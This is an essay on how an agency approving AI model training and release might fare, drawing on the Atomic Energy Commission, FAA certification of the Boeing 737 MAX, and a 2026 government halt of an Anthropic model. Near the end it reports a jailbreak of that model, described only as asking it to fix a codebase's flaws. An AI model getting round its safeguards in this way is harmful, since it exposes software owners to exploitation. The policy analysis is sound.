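The Commission licensed nuclear plants in two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit and then, when the plant was finished, for a license to load fuel and operate. The Commission could grant the permit before it had the final safety data, as long as it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. A construction permit is most like permission to train an AI model, and an operating license is most like permission to release one. Leaving some safety questions for the second step was defensible because a reactor without fuel can't cause a nuclear accident, but a finished model can be dangerous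 even before its release.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, designed to produce about 20 percent more fissile material than it consumed. Engineers had much less experience with this design than with ordinary reactors. The Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, concluded in an internal report that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor would be safe at that site.

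The public learned of these doubts by accident. In June 1956 a hostile congressman suggested to Strauss that the company did not intend to build anything. Strauss replied that he had been invited to the groundbreaking on August 8 and planned to go, although the Commission had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the panel's conclusions while arguing for research money. The Joint Committee asked for the report, but refused the Commission's condition that it be kept confidential. The Commission also denied the governor of Michigan's request for a copy.

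On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do." He said that waiting for reasonable assurance might delay a very important program.

The Joint Committee's response was partly effective. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, proposed to establish the safety panel in law, publish its reports on license applications and require a public hearing on every reactor. The Commission opposed all three measures. But Anderson had attached them to a bill the Commission badly wanted, which would provide $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor beyond the $60 million available from private insurers. Congress passed all of it in 1957 as the Price-Anderson Act. A well-informed legislature could thus force the approver to be more open, but it did so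 while giving the industry one of the things it most needed to expand.

Three labor unions challenged the permit in court and lost in June 1961. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961), the majority held that the Commission could postpone its definitive finding on safety until the company applied to operate the plant, reasoning that reactor technology was changing quickly and problems that looked insoluble might be solved during construction. The majority also gave weight to the fact that the Joint Committee had never asked the Commission to change this procedure, though the Commission had explained it to the committee many times.

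The unions had argued that once the company had spent its money, the Commission would find it hard to refuse a license. The majority answered that the law forbade the Commission to consider the investment and that the company was building at its own risk. The majority would not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought this unrealistic. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant," and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive, useless plant.

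Douglas understood better than the majority how institutions behave, and his point applies directly to AI. A company that has spent months and a lot of money on a training run will put the same pressure on whoever decides whether to release the model. The majority's reliance on the Joint Committee was also weaker than it looked, because a committee pressing for more reactors had little reason to object to a procedure that got them started sooner.

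The Fermi plant received its operating license. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the advisory panel's caution about an unfamiliar design was reasonable. It doesn't prove that the permit was a mistake, because the plant shut down without a dangerous release of radiation.

### Bad news from inside

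Walker's account of the years around 1970 includes two disputes that began with research the Commission itself had paid for.

In the fall of 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission's Livermore laboratory, attacked the Commission's limits on public exposure to radiation. The limits allowed an average dose of 0.17 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year across a large population. Gofman and Tamplin calculated that if everyone in the United States received that dose, it would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. With a population of about 200 million, the first figure implies one extra case for every 2,000 rem of combined dose, however that dose is divided among people.

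The Commission replied that Gofman and Tamplin had estimated the effects of low doses from those of high doses, which might not be valid. It also replied that the whole population could never receive the dose permitted for someone standing at a plant's fence all year. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1 percent of that permitted in gases. If harm is proportional to dose, as Gofman and Tamplin assumed, a hundredth of the dose would cause a hundredth of the cases. The two sides disagreed partly because Gofman and Tamplin were addressing what the rules allowed, while the Commission was addressing what the plants actually released.

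Most radiation experts agreed with the Commission that the risk was far smaller than Gofman and Tamplin claimed. Both men complained that the laboratory was punishing them, in particular by cutting Tamplin's staff, and the Commission denied it. Yet in June 1971 the Commission proposed new design objectives that would cut permissible releases about a hundredfold. If plants could already operate so far below the limit, a lower limit would cost little and would protect the public from a less careful operator. Gofman and Tamplin probably overstated the danger, but they had still found a rule that was looser than it needed to be. Unlike Oppenheimer in 1949, they were arguing about a subject outsiders could discuss openly.

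The second dispute did more damage, because the Commission tried to hide the evidence. As companies built larger reactors, the advisory panel warned that a reactor that lost its cooling water might melt through its containment building, the structure meant to keep radioactivity from escaping. Safety then depended on emergency systems that would pump in more water. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this kind of system on a small, electrically heated model. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had drained the model, without reaching the core.

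The result meant that the Commission's methods for predicting an accident were unreliable. It didn't prove that the emergency systems would fail in a power reactor, because the test core was nine inches long instead of 144 and differed from a real one in other ways. The Commission withheld the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep informed. At the time, utilities were demanding faster licensing, and the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Richard Nixon to support a new breeder reactor. The Commission had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder, over the objections of its own regulatory staff.

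The news came out anyway. The Commission issued interim safety rules in June 1971, and critics called them vague. The public hearings that followed lasted 135 days, produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and led to small but important changes. Walker concludes that the Commission's haste to contain the problem supported the charge that it cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety. The regulatory staff expected to resolve the technical problem fairly soon, so an early and frank announcement might have harmed the agency much less.

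### Calvert Cliffs

The courts' deference to the Commission ended in a dispute over environmental review rather than reactor physics. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions and describe them in a detailed statement. The Commission adopted its formal rules for complying eleven months later. Environmental groups challenged four of those rules in a case involving the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay.

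Under the first rule, the environmental statement would go to the Commission's licensing board with the other papers, but the board would consider it only if someone raised an environmental objection. The second rule barred environmental issues from hearings announced before March 4, 1971. The third required the board to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met their standards. Under the fourth, if a plant already had its construction permit, the Commission would not halt the work or require changes on environmental grounds until the company applied to operate the plant.

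In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the rules in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1971). "The Commission's crabbed interpretation of NEPA makes a mockery of the Act," the judges wrote. They saw no point in putting a statement before a board that was free to ignore it. They also thought it unrealistic to rely on objectors, since there would not always be someone with the "information, energy and money" to challenge the staff, so the Commission had to look for the problems itself. The Commission argued that the country faced a power shortage. The judges accepted that urgency might justify a time limit in a particular case, but not a blanket ban on raising environmental issues.

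The Calvert Cliffs case differed from the 1961 Fermi case mostly in what the judges had to decide. In the Fermi case, they had to decide how much evidence of safety an expert agency needed at an early stage, and the Supreme Court was reluctant to second-guess the agency. In the Calvert Cliffs case, Congress had prescribed a procedure, and any competent judge could tell whether the Commission had followed it. The appeals court acknowledged that it could seldom overturn the substance of a decision reached by the proper procedure. Courts reviewing an AI approver would be in much the same position. They could hold it to clear duties, such as hearing from critics, giving reasons and considering alternatives, without having to judge for themselves whether a model was safe.

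Seaborg left in the summer of 1971. His successor, James Schlesinger, persuaded the Commission not to appeal, and that October he told a meeting of industry groups not to expect it "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles." He said it would now act mainly as a referee for the public. But the Commission still had a legal duty to develop nuclear power.

### The split

The idea of splitting the Commission's double role between separate agencies was almost as old as the role itself. The Joint Committee's staff studied the idea after the Fermi dispute and advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people for a purely regulatory agency. By the early 1970s the industry was much larger, and critics were comparing the Commission to a fox guarding a henhouse.

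The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and 1974 also made reform urgent. Nixon wanted a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably faster. The NRC's *History* records that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation. They hoped for different results and agreed on little else, but this shared aim helps explain why the bill could pass.

According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the commission's two successors opened on January 19, 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development and became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977. The NRC (2014) later credited the separation with making oversight of the industry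 credible, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Congress then dealt with its own conflict of interest. The Joint Committee had both overseen the nuclear program and supported it. *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, an archive description from Stanford University, describes its role in encouraging peaceful uses as significant. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several ordinary committees. It lost a body that knew the subject well enough to get the Fermi report's lessons out of an unwilling agency, but no single group of legislators could any longer decide alone how closely to question the nuclear program.

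### What the monopoly achieved

The best argument for the monopoly is that it kept the means of making a bomb out of private hands. The Commission owned the material, limited how much anyone could borrow, and required reports and inspections. The law also barred Americans from helping to produce fissile material abroad. No company or private group built a nuclear weapon, and that outcome would have been much less certain if plutonium had been traded commercially.

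It is harder to show that the monopoly slowed other governments. The Soviet Union had the bomb three years after the Act, and Britain three years after that. Both might have built it sooner with open access to American research, but nobody can say by how much. From 1954 the United States chose to share civilian nuclear technology, so the strictest controls lasted only eight years.

The Commission's safety record was better than its reputation suggests. Walker credits it with twenty years of conscientious regulation, including strict design standards that the staff imposed against the industry's wishes. As early as 1966, its advisory panel recognized the danger of a core melting through containment and pressed the Commission to investigate. But an accident at a small Army reactor on the Commission's Idaho site killed three operators in January 1961. Walker criticizes both the Commission and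 its opponents, although his position as the NRC's historian might have made him generous to nuclear regulators or hard on the agency that the NRC replaced. The court records support his account of the Fermi permit and the environmental rules.

The Commission's concealment counts against its monopoly even without a disaster. In both the Fermi dispute and the cooling tests, its own experts raised a serious doubt about a program it was trying to advance, and it kept that doubt from people who had a right to know. It could have kept tight control of plutonium without hiding these doubts. Information about a reactor's emergency cooling was of little use to a bomb-maker, so the Commission had no good security reason to conceal the tests. Most of the security benefit came from controlling the material, and the Commission concealed the doubts mostly to protect its program. An AI approver could similarly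 guard model weights and dangerous technical details while publishing its safety findings.

### Where the analogy fails

Fissile material is scarce, and making it takes huge plants. When the Korean War and the hydrogen bomb increased demand, the Commission spent three years and three billion dollars building more, in what Buck calls one of the greatest federal construction projects in peacetime. A kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place at a time, so the Commission could count it, lend it out in small amounts and demand it back. A model's weights are harder to control because they are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, and no agency can recall them once they are on the internet.

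AI chips are a closer match, since they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. But private firms already own them in enormous numbers and use them for many things besides training frontier models. Congress could exempt any research facility too small to make a bomb's worth of material in a reasonable time, and that amount could not shrink much because of physics. A compute threshold for AI, by contrast, would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

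Secrecy would also be much harder to impose for AI research. In 1946 most of the people who knew how to make a bomb had worked for the government under wartime security. AI researchers have published their methods for decades, and they move between rival companies in several countries. A law that made new AI research secret from its creation would leave all the earlier work in circulation.

The second large difference is ownership. The Commission began by taking over plants and laboratories that the Army already controlled, and it had little private industry to displace. When the government took private property, an owner who thought the payment too low could collect half of it and sue for the rest. A new Manhattan Project for AI would have to start with chips and models owned by some of the world's richest companies, and with the staff those companies employ. Even the Commission relied on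 private corporations to run its plants, so public ownership would not stop an AI approver from depending on company experts.

A delay in approval would also matter more for AI than it did for nuclear power. Between 1965 and 1970, the Commission's licensing and inspection work increased by about 600 percent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Utilities complained bitterly, but a reactor that opened late was still worth having. An AI lab that had to wait 18 months while its rival's output doubled every six months would fall behind by a factor of eight.

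Despite these differences, an agency that approves AI would probably face a conflict between promotion and safety similar to the Commission's. The Commission was eager to promote nuclear power largely because it feared that the Soviet Union would win the race for it. A government that fears losing an AI race to China would have the same reason to want quick approvals. AI companies don't need the coaxing that companies needed to enter nuclear power in the 1950s, and Congress could easily make safety the agency's only duty. But the government could still put pressure on the agency through its budget and appointments.

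## The US aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can approve a dangerous product even when safety is its main job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether aircraft are safe enough to fly in the United States, once had a role in promoting aviation, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to promote the industry it regulated. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's mission in 1996. In March 2017, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a dangerous flaw in flight-control software that the agency's engineers did not properly understand. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

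The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, after a company has built and tested the aircraft and before airlines carry passengers in it. The certificate therefore corresponds to release approval for an AI model. Boeing does not need the FAA's permission to start developing a plane.

### Three accounts of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation, which works mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth a great deal to a company but cost each member of the public very little. The company therefore has far more reason to organize than the public does, and it can offer politicians money and votes. By this reasoning, a leading AI company might welcome a licensing law because smaller rivals would struggle to comply with it.

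In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require more proof of capture than a rule that suits an industry, though Stigler's theory makes it tempting to call any such rule captured. An accuser must say what the public interest required, show that regulation repeatedly moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm.

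In a third account, from a chapter of the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty describes how regulators of a complex industry come to depend on it for information and expertise. An official who needs the company's engineers to explain a system will tend to see it as they do, even without lobbying or bad faith. This account explains most of what went wrong with the 737 MAX.

### How Boeing came to check its own plane

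For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Under the present system, set up in 2005, it authorizes a company to run a unit of employees who check the company's designs against federal rules. At Boeing these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they had to represent the FAA in their certification work.

The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep the novel or safety-critical ones. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency had delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks (32 percent) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87 percent) by November 2016, four months before approval.

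Few people at the FAA could check the results. After the crashes, the agency asked for a review of how it had approved the flight controls. The reviewers came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities, and FAA staff who had not worked on the plane. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it, only 24 of them engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program, and some of them were new to the work.

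The FAA at first kept control of two safety analyses that covered the software behind the crashes. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of it to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it stamped the other "rejected" because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing's employees.

### How the software changed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

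Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on an Air Force refueling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The 737 MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

Boeing first designed the airliner's version of MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that commercial flights rarely meet, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

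The new limit made a pilot's reaction time much more important. MCAS could move the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, and the FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within about four seconds. In four seconds the redesigned system could move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees, and in ten it would reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees. The old limit would have stopped it at 0.6 degrees in both cases. Boeing had reason to worry about the slower response. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic."

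Boeing's safety assessment also relied on a doubtful calculation. A failure as serious as this one could have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability *p* that the system would fail by a 1-in-1,000 probability that the plane would be in a particular part of its flight range:

*p* × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴

A system that failed 1 time in 10,000 would pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose. A more basic problem was that a broken sensor can report a steep angle during ordinary flight, so the danger was not limited to the rare conditions Boeing had designed the system for.

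### What the FAA was and was not told

Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS to the FAA, referring to it by name and sometimes calling it new. Boeing maintains that it told regulators many times that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version operate during flight tests.

But Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that emphasizing that MCAS was new might bring a "greater certification and training impact." They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing feature, speed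 trim. One of the authorized representatives, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

On March 30, 2016, a few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

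At least four authorized representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, which Boeing recorded in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone had passed it on to the FAA, and no rule required them to. In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When someone raised the issue of faulty sensor data again in June 2016, a colleague wrongly answered that the system would shut down immediately.

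The papers Boeing submitted would not have corrected the FAA's impression. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents and had not made clear which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing had not updated some of the documents after the redesign. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on matters needing special attention, but none was about MCAS.

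### Two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabilizer, which let them land safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

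On October 29, 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. The plane hit the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX soon after it left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

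China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did on March 13. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Foreign regulators could act on their own judgment while the FAA, which had approved the plane, hesitated. That safeguard would disappear if one body made the final decision for the whole world.

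### Was it capture?

The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture." Some of its evidence goes beyond MCAS. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing over lightning protection on the 787 and a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who answered reported "undue pressure." In a later survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56 percent thought that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

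This evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Few would dispute that the public has an interest in a plane that one bad sensor can't bring down, the FAA gave way to Boeing more than once, and Boeing's employees deliberately tried to limit scrutiny of MCAS. But there is no sign that FAA officials understood the danger and approved the plane anyway as a favor to Boeing. The agency's dependence on Boeing's knowledge better explains its approval of MCAS. The capture was weak rather than strong, since flying would be much more dangerous without any certification.

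The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a less dramatic conclusion in February 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. This finding is more worrying for anyone designing an approver, because a rule that only required everyone to follow the procedure would not have helped.

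There are serious arguments for delegation. No regulator can employ as many specialists as a manufacturer, and most aviation authorities delegate. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called the safety record of FAA-certified aircraft "exemplary" and said that even extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely enough involved.

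That record is good evidence that delegation can work. It is weaker evidence for the system the FAA used on the 737 MAX, because aircraft stay in service for decades and many of those flights were on planes the FAA had certified under earlier arrangements. The defense also overstates what the agency needed. One Boeing employee had questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in a short email, so discovering the problem did not require 1,500 engineers. The FAA needed a few experienced people to look closely at whatever was new, and a way for Boeing's representatives to reach them directly. Boeing's procedures instead told representatives to try to settle problems inside the company first. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

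### Delegation after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for its certification unit and makes it illegal to interfere with that person's work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds if the MAX's flight-control software activated wrongly, but one of its test pilots took more than ten in a simulator. Under the act, the FAA can't delegate the review of a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

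Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that when the FAA was testing the repaired plane, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. In February 2021 the inspector general found that Boeing's certification staff still lacked adequate independence, and made 14 recommendations. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chairman, Peter DeFazio, urged the FAA to implement the new law without delay.

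In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. The FAA capped Boeing's production but did not end delegation. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual planes. FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff take alternate weeks, which lets the FAA regularly compare its own inspections with Boeing's.

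The same month, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards. If so, the legal protections had not removed the pressure, although this time the FAA found out about it.

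### How far this carries to AI

The knowledge gap between an AI approver and the companies it oversaw would probably be even wider than the gap between the FAA and Boeing. Aircraft engineers can draw on agreed standards and decades of accident reports, while AI developers don't fully understand why their models behave as they do. An approver would depend on the company most when deciding whether to allow a training run, because there would be no finished model to test.

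The history of MCAS also shows how an approval can go out of date. The FAA treated the 737 MAX as the latest version of a design it had first certified in 1967, so it concentrated on the parts that had changed. MCAS, one of those parts, became four times as powerful during development, and the safety documents did not reflect the change. AI companies routinely make changes of this kind. A company could get permission to train a model that needs close human direction, then use additional post-training to turn it into one that runs research by itself. An approver would need rules on which changes cancel an earlier permission, and the people making those changes would need to report them.

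Kevin Wei and colleagues studied capture in AI policy early, before any American body had power over new models. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), they interviewed 17 policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies shaping the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control of information. These are the impressions of a small group and don't establish that capture had taken place. But control of information was the main problem at the FAA, and it would matter more once an approver had to judge particular models.

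Independent auditors could reduce an approver's dependence on the companies, but there are few of them. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the fall of 2026 took roughly 28 person-weeks. If five companies each trained a successor every two months, and each successor needed the same effort, the 30 audits a year would take about 18 full-time people. A government could easily pay 18 people, but finding them would be harder, because most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies that do it, and some who have left still own shares in them.

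Existing auditors are also open to pressure. If a company can choose its auditor, an auditor who criticizes it risks losing future work, as Boeing's representatives risked trouble with their managers. The approver could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all applicants. It would still need enough expertise of its own to tell a good audit from a bad one.

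### Capture by a political faction

The theories of Stigler and of Carpenter and Moss concern capture by industry, but a president, a party or a group of officials can also capture an approver. A regulator captured by industry tends to be too lenient, or to set rules that only large companies can meet. A regulator captured by a political faction may be very strict with the faction's opponents while approving its allies with little scrutiny.

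In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Richard Nixon told aides that the newspaper's owner would have trouble because it had television licenses to renew. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, later contested the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both but spent heavily defending them. An AI company that needed permission for every successor system would be easier to threaten than a broadcaster. A government that named some developers its "trusted partners" could also help its friends without refusing anyone else.

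Outsiders need experts to detect capture by industry, because they have to compare the approver's decisions with the technical facts. They can detect capture by a faction by comparing how the approver treated similar applicants, which requires published decisions and dates more than technical skill.

Fixed terms and limits on dismissal protect an approver from a president, but they also make it harder for elected officials to correct an agency that has grown too close to the companies. Closer presidential control makes that correction easier but leaves the approver more exposed to pressure from the president. Technical staff whom neither the companies nor the president can easily dismiss would help with both problems. Without them, a government that relied on one favored company for its expertise could let that company's engineers write the test its rivals had to pass.

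## The White House and the release of frontier models in 2026

Congress has never required companies by law to get permission before releasing an AI model. Yet in late June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were waiting for federal officials to let them offer their newest models to the public. President Trump's administration had gained the power to approve releases by combining a voluntary review program with its existing power over exports. Some of its measures also affected the researchers who build successor models, though it did not claim any power to approve training.

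### The executive order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from wide release. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest ones.

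The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing will be covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

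News reports generally described the 30 days as a review before public release, but in the order they are the 30 days before release to the trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with those partners before public release. Just Security's essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that a company and the government might even agree never to release a model more widely.

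The test measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold, although it might greatly speed up development of the next generation.

Trump also stated that this part of the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for the release of new AI models or for their "development," which would include training. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a company with a complaint about its review would have to sue under some other law.

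### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

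Three days later the government reversed itself. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

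Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The administration may have wanted its letter about exports to remove Fable 5 from the domestic market, as it did in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were trying to block the model for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. One official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

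### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had no obvious reason to invent a problem.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side, describing a grave vulnerability that made a "cyber weapon" operable, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

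Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described a narrow technique that consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier companies.

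On June 30, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several of the weaker models it had tested on the same task, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned on June 12. Every model Anthropic tested could write that code too, including its own small and inexpensive Haiku 4.5.

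These are a company's tests of its own product, but they are specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. If a Chinese model could already do the work, withholding Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from China. The government's best argument was about what might come next, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so a small gap in them deserved attention, but it is much more doubtful that the gap justified a worldwide recall.

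Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks emphasized the jailbreak, while the official who spoke to Axios wanted time to strengthen the government's defenses. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. All three could be true, but they implied different conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak in days, but it could not secure the government's networks.

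On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked three questions that a published standard would have answered in advance: whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

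### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a large body of rules. BIS can restrict a product by publishing a new rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company in confidence that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls using them to restrict AI models and access to those models unprecedented.

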